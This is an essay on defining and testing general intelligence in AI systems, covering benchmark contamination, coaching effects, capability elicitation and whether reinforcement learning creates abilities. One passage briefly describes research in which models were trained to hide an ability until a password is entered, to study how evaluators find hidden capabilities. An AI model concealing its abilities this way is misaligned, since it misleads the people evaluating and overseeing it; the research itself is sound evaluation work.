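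General intelligence is harder to recognise than addition because it has no exact specification, but that doesn't make a system's history part of the definition. Good translation has no exact specification either, and people still judge translations by comparing them with the original, without needing to know where the translator studied.

Yudkowsky's satire has also held up only in part. Developers got language models to do a wide range of things largely by adding data and computing power, which is close to what the foolish experts proposed, without first finding a short specification of intelligence. People may need such a specification to write a mind by hand, but they evidently don't need one to train a capable system.

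### Whether deleted knowledge would grow back

The difference between a typed-in table and a system that understands sums still matters even if we ignore where each came from. Yudkowsky suggested a test for it in *Truly Part of You*, another essay from 2007. He took up McDermott's old complaint that AI programmers would create a symbol called HAPPINESS, link it to another called STATE-OF-MIND, and suppose that the program now knew something about happiness. That claim would have looked much more doubtful if they had called the second symbol G1073.

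Yudkowsky tests a piece of knowledge by asking whether it would come back if someone deleted it. A pupil who has only memorised that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees can't recover the fact after forgetting it, but a pupil who understands parallel lines can work it out again. How the pupil first learned the fact doesn't matter, so one who heard it from a teacher passes the test if they could now derive it.

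Levesque's room shows how the test would work for addition. A user who finds a page torn out of the huge book of totals can't restore it by following the rest of the book's instructions. But if someone erases 7 + 8 from the pamphlet's small table, a user who has noticed that each row goes up by one can fill it in again. In another version, Levesque replaces the table with two rulers, which the user slides against each other to read off each sum. The user could reconstruct the whole table with them.

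A system can pass the test for some of its knowledge and fail it for the rest. If someone deleted the statement that a particular dog has a heart, a program like Cyc could infer it again from the rule that all dogs have hearts. If they deleted the rule, a person would probably have to type it back in. Nobody can work out some facts by thinking, such as the name of a stranger's cat, so forgetting them isn't evidence about intelligence. The test also can't apply to all of a system's knowledge at once, because a system that lost everything, including its ability to reason, would have no means of regenerating it.

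A pocket calculator would fail the test even though it adds correctly, so a system can have a capability without passing. The test belongs with definitions based on learning, since it measures whether a system can acquire something it lacks, using what it still has. But the system need not have learned that thing before. Swampman would pass wherever Davidson would have, and so would a hand-written mind with the same powers of reasoning. Block's machine would fail, because if someone cut a conversation out of its tape, it couldn't work out what Aunt Bertha would have said.

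## What a test score shows when the training is unknown

It is hard to delete one piece of knowledge from a large language model cleanly enough to see whether it grows back. People usually judge a system by a test score instead, which raises the evidence question. The argument that a score can't show general intelligence to someone who knows nothing about the system's training goes like this:

1. To call a system generally intelligent is to say that it can do a vast range of tasks.
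2. A tester can try only a few of them and has to infer the rest.
3. The inference is sound only if the system isn't much better at the tested tasks than at the others.
4. Preparation for a test can make a system much better at the tested tasks than at the others.
5. Whether a system had such preparation is a fact about its training.
6. So a tester needs facts about training, even to apply a definition that never mentions it.

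The last step of this argument is doubtful, because a tester may be able to choose tasks that nobody could have prepared the system for. Even if the argument is sound, it concerns how people recognise general intelligence, not what general intelligence is.

### Two systems with the same score

Suppose two language models, X and Y, each correctly answer 90 of the 100 questions on a public test. A tester then writes 100 new questions of the same kind, and people who have seen neither set find the two sets equally hard. X gets 88 of the new questions right, and Y gets 35.

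A system with a real success rate of 90% will often score 3 points higher or lower on 100 questions by luck, so X's two results agree. Luck can't explain Y's drop of 55 points. The likeliest explanation is *contamination*, the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. If Y remembers the answers to a share $m$ of the public questions and does as well on the remainder as it does on new ones, then

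$$m + 0.35\,(1 - m) = 0.90, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \frac{0.55}{0.65} \approx 0.85.$$

On this assumption Y had memorised about 85 of the 100 answers.

The tester found this out without seeing any training records. A performance definition also classifies Y correctly, because the new questions are among the tasks it covers and Y can't do them. So new questions can replace much of the knowledge about training that the tester would otherwise need. The tester still needs to know either that training ended before the questions existed or that the developers never saw them. That is far easier to establish than the contents of trillions of words of training data.

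New questions don't stay new for long. Once a tester publishes them, developers may train on them, either deliberately or because they collect text from the whole web. A tester who keeps the questions secret still has to send them to the company that runs the model.

They also don't support an inference to other *kinds* of task. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) discusses a test, given to many animals including humans, in which subjects pick which of two boards has more dots. The paper notes that a programmer can fairly easily write software that solves this task perfectly. That software will get every new pair of boards right, with no contamination. If a chimpanzee did as well, it would be reasonable to expect it to have other abilities too, because no chimpanzee can do only this one task. Software can be written to do nothing else, so a perfect score is much weaker evidence that it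 has other abilities, as Maudlin would expect.

### Coaching and schooling

Psychologists have long had the same problem with people. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) describes two college students who practised repeating strings of digits, a common task in intelligence tests. Most adults can repeat about seven digits. After roughly 250 hours of practice, one student could repeat 68 and the other 82, and the first reached 106 after another 350 hours. A tester who didn't know about the practice would think the first student had an astonishing memory. But in a 2019 study by Norris and colleagues, training people on digits didn't even improve their memory for strings of letters.

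Simply retaking a test also raises scores. When Bors and Vigneau gave people the same 36 Raven's matrices three times, about 45 days apart, they got around two more right each time. Researchers who later tracked people's eye movements attributed such gains largely to better test-taking strategies, with little improvement in reasoning.

In *Score gains on g-loaded tests* (2007), te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier combined 64 studies covering 26,990 people to examine whether gains from retesting and coaching are gains in *g*, the common factor behind people's scores on different tests. Each part of an intelligence test has a "*g* loading", which expresses how strongly it reflects *g*. If practice raised *g* itself, people should improve most on the parts with the highest loadings. After statistical corrections, the researchers instead found a correlation of −1 between loadings and gains,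 as te Nijenhuis (2014) recounts, meaning that people gained less on parts with higher loadings. For example, the correlation would be −1 if parts with loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 showed gains of 1, 3 and 5 points.

A perfect correlation is very rare in psychology, and this one is partly due to the corrections. It also doesn't prove that *g* stayed exactly the same, since larger gains in test-specific skills could hide a small rise in it. But it is good evidence that most of what people gain from coaching isn't general.

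School also prepares people for intelligence tests, and the usual verdict on it is much kinder. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates from 42 datasets. More intelligent children tend to stay at school longer, so a simple comparison of people with more and less schooling would be misleading. The studies used three designs to get round this problem:

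| Comparison | People | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|---|
| People with similar earlier test scores but different amounts of schooling | 51,645 | 1.2 |
| People affected and unaffected by a change in the law on compulsory schooling | 456,963 | 2.1 |
| Children born on either side of the cutoff date for starting school | 107,204 | 5.2 |

Each design has a weakness. In the first, two people with the same score at eleven may have differed in ability, because every test involves some luck, and the abler one is more likely to have gone on to university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* gives this kind of reason for doubting that higher education raises intelligence at all. The second design mostly measures the effect on people who would otherwise have left school as early as the law allowed. The third gives the largest figure, but the children were only about ten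 when tested, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that checked whether the gain lasted into adulthood. In that design, tests of material that schools teach directly also showed a bigger gain (6.2 points) than other tests (3.8).

Even so, the three designs have different flaws and all support the same conclusion. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) also found effects on working memory and abstract reasoning, as well as knowledge, among 6,567 children aged nine to eleven.

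On present evidence, we can't treat schooling as a real gain and coaching as a distortion on the grounds that only schooling raises *g*. In *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) studied 1,091 Scots who took ten tests at about seventy, most of whom had also taken an intelligence test at eleven. They compared statistical models in which schooling improves later scores by raising *g* with one in which it improves particular skills directly. The model with only direct effects fitted best, and in it schooling improved scores on seven of the ten tests. However, the study covers a single group of people, and the other models also fitted reasonably well. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob had a larger collection of studies but couldn't determine whether schooling raises *g*, because most of those studies looked at separate tests.

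A better reason concerns sampling. Suppose a vocabulary test asks for the meanings of 40 words chosen at random from a list of 40,000. A pupil who learns 4,000 new words from the list through a year of reading will know about 4 more of the words on the test. The rise in score correctly suggests that the pupil has learned another tenth of the list. If a coach teaches another pupil the 40 words on the test, that pupil's score rises to 40 out of 40, although the pupil has learned at most 0.1% of the list. Both pupils prepared, but only the second pupil's preparation favoured the words on the test.

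Schooling is mostly like the year of reading. It teaches things that people use outside tests, and in the first two designs its effects were still present at average ages of 63 and 48. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* also lists test-taking skills among the things pupils may pick up at school, so some of its effect may be specific to tests. The argument at the start therefore needs a small correction. A tester needs to know whether a system's training favoured the test over everything the test stands for, but not whether the system was trained or how much.

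### Success at something new

Gignac and Szodorai account for preparation in their definition of intelligence. They define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" using perceptual and cognitive processes. Their definition of artificial intelligence replaces the person with an artificial system and the processes with computational algorithms. They call success at something a system has studied *achievement*, and outstanding success after long practice *expertise*. In 2024 they concluded that AI systems had shown a good deal of achievement, perhaps some expertise, and much less intelligence.

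Psychologists restrict access to intelligence tests so that people can't practise the questions. AI researchers, by contrast, have trained systems on Raven's-type puzzles, and a review of that work criticised the standard version for having only 60 questions, too few to train on.

In the theory of human abilities that Gignac and Szodorai favour, efficient learning is one of 17 broad abilities, not the essence of intelligence. They also cite "inspection time", the shortest glimpse someone needs to tell which of two lines is longer, typically about 45 milliseconds. The task requires hardly any knowledge or learning, yet people who need less time tend to do better on complex mental tests, with a correlation of about −0.5. Gignac and Szodorai share Chollet's concern with novelty, but unlike him they side with performance definitions on the question of learning.

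Under the operational definition, a task is novel if the examinee has had no exposure to it and, ideally, doesn't even know what type of question to expect. This makes intelligence depend on the examinee's past. If Davidson had filled in the same tax form every year, filling it in again would count as achievement. Swampman, his physical duplicate, is a few hours old and has had no exposure to the form, so he shows intelligence when he fills it in. It is hard to believe that, of two physically identical men doing the same thing, only one shows intelligence.

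Novelty can instead be defined by what a system contains now, regardless of what it saw before. A task is novel to a system to the extent that the system has no stored answer and no ready-made method for it. The form is then equally familiar to Davidson and Swampman, and a matrix test is new again to someone who took it forty years ago and has completely forgotten it. Past exposure matters only because it usually leaves traces. This definition has the same problem as Xu's, since a system with a good method for everything would never face a novel task and so could never show any intelligence.

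Nobody can tell whether a task is new to a language model by inspecting the model. Testers can instead look at the training data, use questions written after training ended, or draw questions at random from a huge set. For example, there are about $8 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose two twelve-digit numbers to multiply. Even if each of the tens of trillions of tokens in a model's training data recorded a different product, the data would cover at most about one pair in ten billion. A tester can therefore be nearly certain that a random pair is new to the model while knowing almost nothing about its training.

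A test question can be new to a system even if its format, the method it needs and the ideas behind it are all familiar. For example, a system that knows long multiplication may be given two numbers it has never multiplied before. A completely novel task would be useless in a test, because a system can't do better than guess if nothing it brings to the task is relevant. Test designers therefore have to decide how unfamiliar a task must be, and requiring it to be "novel" doesn't settle that.

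#### A general factor among models

Gignac and Szodorai also define artificial *general* intelligence as the shared variance in AI systems' scores, which is roughly the extent to which systems that do well on one task do well on others. By this definition, AGI is a property of a group of systems, not a level that a single system reaches, and it could exist among very weak systems.

Two early studies, both from 2023 and unpublished at the time, looked for a general factor in AI models' test scores. One, led by Ryan Burnell, compared 29 language models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks, slightly higher than the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of people. The other, by Ilić, found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variation among 1,232 models on 22 tasks. A model's number of parameters correlated at only 0.49 with its score on that factor.

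A common factor might seem to solve the evidence problem, because it would let a tester infer a model's performance on untested tasks from a few tested ones. But differences in preparation can produce such a factor on their own. Suppose that models' scores on each of several public tests vary independently, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so that a good score on one test predicts nothing about the others. Now suppose that half the developers train their models on all the tests, which adds 20 points to each score. The added points have a variance of $20^2/4 = 100$, the same as the original variance of $10^2 = 100$, so any two tests now have a correlation of

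$$\frac{100}{100 + 100} = 0.5.$$

This is close to what psychologists find in people, but here it reflects only who trained on the tests. The two studies may not have this problem, but their correlations can't rule it out. Gignac and Szodorai recognize the danger and suggest that "artificial general achievement" may be a better name for what the studies found.

### Practising for the benchmark

In their later proposal, Burnell and colleagues judge a system only by what it accomplishes, but they still want testers to use private, *held-out* tasks, which are kept out of the training data. They reason that if a system has already seen solutions or strategies for the test items, its score is unlikely to indicate general intelligence. Applying their performance definition therefore requires knowing something about the system's training. They also ask for an independent party to audit the tasks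 and results, and for several formats of each task, since quirks of format can raise or lower scores.

Their demand is hard to apply equally to people and machines because it includes the word "strategies". The adults in their comparison group learned plenty of strategies for exam questions at school, so if exposure to a strategy disqualifies a machine's answer, it should also disqualify many of the human answers.

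SWE-bench Verified is a public coding test made up of 500 problems from real software projects. A model has to change a project's code so that it passes a set of automatic checks. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the test and said that it had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that reject correct solutions.

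That comes to at least 82 faulty problems, so any model that solves more than 418 of the 500 must have passed some checks that can reject correct solutions. It may have been lucky, or it may have remembered the change that the project's programmers made. Contamination raises a score and faulty checks lower it, and the score alone isn't enough to determine the size of either effect. OpenAI isn't a neutral judge, because it sells models that competed on this benchmark, but its findings also cast doubt on its own earlier scores.

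Developers can check for contamination themselves. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared each of 1,535 training tasks with each of 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. It looked for identical stretches of text, near-duplicates, and tasks that matched in meaning but not in wording. Such a check doesn't cover the rest of the underlying model's training data.

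Training can also prepare a model for a test without including any of its questions. Three of the 12 groups, for example, are versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model works through a computer's command line, and the team's training tasks were for command-line work. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt called this "training on the test task" in a 2024 paper, *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They don't regard it as cheating, but they showed that it can distort comparisons. At the time, newer models did better than older ones trained with a similar amount of computation, both on a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects and on a set of school mathematics problems. When they gave all the models the same extra training on material similar to the tests, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared.

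New questions can't reveal this kind of preparation. Model X scored 90% on the old questions and 88% on the new ones, but it might have practised on 50,000 others just like them. Whether that matters depends on what the tester wants to know. The score isn't misleading for an employer who needs software bugs fixed, because a model that has practised fixing bugs is like the pupil who spent a year reading. But if someone takes the same score as a sign of general intelligence, the model is more like the pupil who learned the 40 words, because fixing bugs is only one small part of what the score is being used to measure.

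Dominguez-Olmedo and his colleagues propose giving every model the same preparation before comparing them, so that testers don't need to know how much practice each model has already had. But the test then measures what a model can do after that preparation, which brings it somewhat closer to a definition of intelligence based on learning.

#### Predicting errors from training

Testers can also use facts about a model's training to decide where to look for weaknesses, as R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues did in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They compared the quirks of language models to human back pain and love of fatty food, which are traces of what evolution shaped people for. Because language models are trained to predict the next word in internet text, McCoy's team predicted that the models would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood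 should make no difference, such as forming an acronym from a list of words. They expected the likelihood of the question to matter too, but less.

The prediction about answers held up well. When GPT-4 was asked to decode a simple cipher, it succeeded 51% of the time if the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% if it was an unlikely one, even though the decoding rule was the same. Most testers would have written only natural-sounding sentences and so greatly overestimated how well GPT-4 could apply that rule.

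McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated the tests on o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. o1 did better overall but still did best on likely answers and common versions of a task, and it produced less reasoning to get those right. Both models are old, so these results are weak evidence of how large the effect is in current models. A model that writes and runs a short decoding program should not be affected.

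Knowledge of training is useful to a tester but not indispensable, since someone without it could have found the same weakness by trying many kinds of sentence and noticing which ones went wrong. McCoy's team knew about the training and so knew where to look, which is a considerable advantage when there are far more possible tests than anyone can run.

### Relativity and other unsolved problems

Hassabis has suggested a test of general intelligence that seems impossible to describe without mentioning training data. Developers would train a system only on what people knew up to about 1911, then see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. Einstein's equations would be an astonishing result from that system, but from a present-day model they show only that its training data included them.

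The test mentions training data because that is the practical way to control what a system knows. It tests whether a system can get from the evidence available in 1911 to the theory of 1915, and an accidental duplicate of the 1911 system would do exactly as well. So the proposal is relevant to the evidence question but does not support a definition that requires a particular origin.

The test would also be hard to run fairly. A single modern footnote in a scanned book could reveal the answer. The developers already know the theory, so they could unintentionally choose texts that lead towards it, which is the kind of help Chollet's developer-aware condition is intended to exclude. Failure would show very little, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 failed too. Testers could avoid some of these difficulties by inventing a simulated world after training has ended, choosing its laws at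 random, and asking the system to discover them by experiment. ARC-AGI-3 does something similar with small games.

Another way to avoid the difficulty is to set problems that nobody has solved. If a system solves one, it can't have memorised the solution from its training data. This is a strong reply to the argument from contamination, and it would apply to OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem if that solution proves correct.

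It does require that the problem really was unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5's search was useful, but it had found solutions that other people had already published.

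Announcements also tend to leave out failures. A system that solves 5 open problems after trying 1,000 has a success rate of 0.5%, but if the company mentions only the 5, outsiders can't tell it apart from a system that solved 5 out of 6.

Even a very narrow system can be the first to solve an open problem. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to settle since the 1930s, by searching through the consequences of a few equations for about eight days. Nobody had a proof to give it, but nobody thought it was generally intelligent, because all it could do was prove things from equations. A tester who uses an open problem doesn't have to worry that the system has seen the answer, but still has to try the system on other tasks, such as calming a frightened patient or organising a wedding, to find out whether it can do them.

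## Whether training creates an ability or brings out one already there

A system that fails to calm a frightened patient or organise a wedding may lack the ability, or it may only have misunderstood the instructions. If it then succeeds after seeing a few examples or getting some extra training, it may have had the ability all along, or it may have just learned it. Unless there is a way to tell these cases apart, a definition of general intelligence can't count what a system can already do while ignoring what it can learn.

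### Trying and succeeding

According to the conditional analysis of ability, which goes back to the philosopher G. E. Moore in the 1910s, someone can do something if they would do it if they tried. In this sense, a sleeping pianist can play the piano, unlike a sleeping person who has never had a lesson.

J. L. Austin pointed out in 1956 that a golfer who tries to hole a short putt and misses may still have been able to hole it. We can deal with this case by requiring only that he would reliably succeed when he tries. Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised a harder problem in the 1960s, which is that people are sometimes unable to try. A man might well pick up a spider if he tried, but if fear prevents him from ever trying, it seems wrong to say that he can.

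Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the analysis to machine-learning models. Since it is debatable whether a model tries to do anything, they ask instead what best explains its output. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. They identify the model with its parameters and architecture, so the prompt's wording and the method for picking each output word are background conditions.

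They also propose a test of whether a model is "trying" to do a task. Suppose a model answers 57 when someone asks for 23 + 34. If it was trying to add, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and stay the same when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" If the prompt had told the model to output 57 whatever the question, changing the numbers would make no difference, so the correct answer would be a coincidence. The tester discards outputs that fail and measures how often the rest are correct.

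Discarding the outputs where a model didn't try to answer can make it look more capable than it is. A model that adds small numbers correctly and replies "I don't know" to everything else would have a perfect record on the sums it tried. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries only a narrow range of questions, but they don't say how narrow is too narrow.

They discuss a version of Chisholm and Lehrer's problem. Suppose developers trained a model so thoroughly against hate speech that no prompt could make it try to write any. The model would seem to have lost the ability, even if it would still succeed if it tried. They suggest adding a requirement that the system have a practically available action that would lead to success. For a language model, they measure availability by how probable the relevant output is. This makes the ability a matter of degree and leaves open how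 improbable an output can be before the model loses the ability to produce it.

### How much help to allow

A tester who gives no help can miss abilities. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) compares language models with infants, who may know more than they can show because of limited memory or motor control. According to *The Elicitation Game*, people have often found hidden abilities in models, sometimes long after release. To study ways of finding them, the researchers trained models to hide an ability until someone enters a password, which reveals the ability without teaching the model anything.

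With unlimited training, though, almost any large network can learn to do almost anything. If that much training were allowed in deciding which abilities a network has, an untrained network with random parameters would already "have" the ability to translate French, much as Aristotle's newborn is a knower only because she could learn.

Harding and Sharadin allow any prompt but no change to the parameters, because they regard a model with new parameters as a new model. This rule is clear, but it counts a good deal of learning as ability the model already had. Suppose a prompt contains a 300-page grammar and dictionary of a language that wasn't in the model's training data, and the model then translates the language well. Its translations change when the sentences change, so it passes the test for trying, and by their definition it could translate the language all along. Most people would say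 it had just learned to. The test rules out prompts that give away the answer, because then the model is only repeating it, but it doesn't rule out prompts that teach. Dherin and colleagues also found that reading examples can have the same effect as changing the parameters, which makes it seem arbitrary to allow one and not the other.

In a footnote, Harding and Sharadin suggest another limit, on the computation used in further training. If a model can master a task after further training that takes very little computation compared with its original training, it probably had the ability already. But a small fraction of a very large training run can still be a lot of computation. One per cent of a run of $10^{25}$ operations is $10^{23}$, the amount of total training computation that the European Commission takes as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

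Other researchers limit the size of the change to the model or its input:

- *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained parameters. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and one with all its parameters fine-tuned. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.
- *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) uses the length of a "soft prompt", a series of numbers that training adjusts and that takes the place of words in the input. Getting a model to repeat a single token took very little, while its chess kept improving with hundreds of tokens.
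- *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) uses the length of the shortest program that achieves a given score with the model's help. The tasks were mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions. After pretraining, a few kilobytes were sometimes enough for a strong score, but often it took megabytes or gigabytes. After later training, less than one kilobyte was enough.

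The last result shows that whether later training created the ability depends heavily on the limit the tester sets. With a limit of one kilobyte, a few short paragraphs of text, later training often created the ability, but with a limit of a gigabyte, the ability was already there after pretraining and later training only made it easier to reach.

#### Counting the information

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much useful information a model takes from its training examples. They start with how much each answer surprises the model. An answer that the model gave a probability of 1/4 carries $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of surprise, and one it was certain of carries none. The measure is

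$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - nL,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's surprise at the $i$-th answer just before training on it, and $L$ is the finished model's average surprise at new examples from the same source.

Suppose a model has to sort fifty invented words into four groups. If it already represents which words belong together, and only has to find out which of four ways of labelling the groups the tester wants, the first answer resolves this and the total is 2 bits. If it has to learn each word's group separately, each of the fifty words adds 2 bits, for a total of 100. If the labels are random every time, the model's loss on each answer is 2 bits, but the finished model has the same loss on new examples, so the total is zero. It has learned nothing useful, like the mole-sorting network that developers trained on random labels.

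*Bits That Count* applied this measure to several families of models, on tasks ranging from arithmetic to science questions. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and often a few bits from one example were enough. This is the best evidence that the two cases really differ, but it doesn't provide a sharp boundary, since no particular number between 2 and 100 separates them. Donoway and colleagues also prove that the result depends on the training procedure, so it describes the model and the procedure together.

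Which cases count as learning also depends on which limit is used. In the chess example below, an untrained network gets the rules, which fit on a page or two, and then plays tens of millions of games against itself, as AlphaZero did.

| What the tester limits | Password unlocks an ability | 300-page grammar in the prompt | Chess from the rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to parameters | Already able | Already able | Not yet able |
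| Computation | Already able | Already able | Not yet able |
| Information from outside | Already able | Not yet able | Already able |

A sensible rule has to limit both the information and the computation a tester can use. Limiting only information implies that an untrained network can play superb chess, which is absurd, while limiting only computation lets the tester supply as much knowledge as fits in the prompt.

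### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Developers now train many language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A program checks the model's attempts, and training makes rewarded outputs more likely. Models trained this way do much better at mathematics and programming, and many people took this to mean that the models had learned new ways to reason.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting a problem as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The models included versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000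 mathematics problems and tested it on those problems, 821 similar ones it hadn't practised, and a separate set called MATH500. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Practised, 1 attempt | Practised, 256 | Similar, 1 | Similar, 256 | MATH500, 1 | MATH500, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
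| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Training made a very large difference when the models had one attempt at each problem. With 256 attempts, the original model caught up with the trained one, and it was slightly ahead of the final trained version on all three sets. Between steps 150 and 450, the trained model gained 16 points on the problems it practised but only 3 on similar ones, so much of the later improvement was specific to the practised problems. Part of the early gain may just be tidier answers, because Yue and colleagues gave the original model no examples to follow, and they note that such models often produce badly formatted or nonsensical responses without them.

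#### What repeated attempts do to a score

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is

$$1 - 0.98^{256} \approx 0.994.$$

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. Training that raises the chance per attempt to 60% makes the model thirty times as likely to succeed on its first try, but adds only about 0.6 percentage points to its chance of succeeding at least once in 256.

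Training can even lower a model's score when the model gets many attempts at each problem. Suppose a model has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each of two problems, and training raises the first chance to 100% and lowers the second to 0. The average chance of solving a problem rises from 2% to 50% with one attempt, but falls from 99.4% to 50% with 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found this kind of narrowing on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. Given enough attempts, one model could solve 23 of the problems before training and only 19 afterward, all of which it could already solve.

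Lucky guesses are a concern because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that looked easy to guess and read the original model's reasoning on the hardest of those it had solved. The model had produced at least one valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge. They found the same pattern in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass all the checks by luck.

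#### Evidence that training adds something

Yue and colleagues concluded that their trained models' reasoning abilities were "bounded by" those of the original models. Some of their results fit this conclusion less well. Among about fifty programming problems that they list individually, the trained model solved one that the original never did, though it also failed four that the original solved. They also tried six reinforcement-learning methods, and with each one the trained model scored slightly higher than the original on MATH500 when given 256 attempts per problem, by at most 1.2 points.

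By contrast, training a small model on worked solutions from a stronger one clearly extended what it could solve. The trained model beat the original at every number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines this kind of help with reinforcement learning. Its method uses repeated attempts to find problems at or beyond a model's limit, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model picked up. Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models improved both on one attempt and on 256. Training that includes reinforcement learning can therefore take a model past its earlier limit, but the teacher may have supplied what was new.

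Reinforcement learning can create abilities from scratch in other settings, as AlphaZero shows. Yue and colleagues suggest that language models are different because there are so many possible texts that a model has to rely on its earlier training to find any worth rewarding. They leave open whether much more training would overcome this, and their largest model had 32 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence about the far larger systems of 2026.

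Testing a model with 256 attempts can also miss solutions that it rarely produces. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has only about a 2.5% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training then raises the chance per attempt to 1 in 10, the model will almost always solve the problem at least once, and training will appear to have created the ability. Someone on Yue's side could reply that the original model could already produce the solution.

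That reply is too permissive. Harding and Sharadin describe an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any text, including a correct proof of any provable theorem. If a tiny chance were enough for a model to have an ability, UNIFORM could do everything that anyone can do in writing, and training could never give a model a new ability.

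### Whether a rare success counts

A darts player who hits the bullseye once in fifty throws will almost certainly hit it during an afternoon, but we wouldn't say that he can hit the bullseye. Similarly, a model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt isn't reliable enough to count as able to solve it, at least when it gets only one attempt. By this standard, reinforcement learning created abilities in Yue's experiments, even if the trained models never wrote a solution that the original models couldn't have written.

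A low success rate can be enough when attempts are easy to check. If a model writes a correct program once in fifty tries and automatic checks reject the other forty-nine, the model and checks together reliably produce correct programs. The same success rate is useless for advising a patient, because nothing can pick out the good advice before the patient hears the rest. Harding and Sharadin also note that for harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, even one success may be a concern, so the required reliability depends on the task.

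How often a system succeeds before training measures how much information it was missing. If it succeeds 2% of the time, picking out a success takes $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ bits. If UNIFORM chooses from 100,000 tokens, it has a 1 in $10^{5000}$ chance of writing a particular proof of 1,000 tokens, and picking that out would take over 16,000 bits. So training can reasonably be said to have "brought out" the first ability and to have to supply nearly all of the second, although neither system had the ability beforehand.

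### Stating the conditions of the test

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B could solve 10% of the practised problems with one attempt at each, or 67% with 256 attempts and a way to check them. Either figure could be what the model "can do", so a performance definition has to specify how many attempts a system gets, what checks them, and what instructions, examples, tools and further training are allowed. Changing the harness can make as much difference as changing the number of attempts.

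Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to get the same instructions, tools, response format and any examples. Harding and Sharadin object to using identical prompts for different models, because wording that works for one may not work for another, and they would rather find the best conditions for each. A reasonable compromise is to give every system the same amount of help but let the tester choose its form. If the amount differed, a model could appear more able just because someone had worked longer on its prompt.

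Every test must allow some learning, since even H.M. had to take in the instructions. A test that allows years of teaching measures how well a system learns but gives little evidence of what it can do now. People regularly decide how much learning to allow without much theory. An employer who says a new recruit can do the job usually allows for a week of being shown around, but not for a three-year degree.
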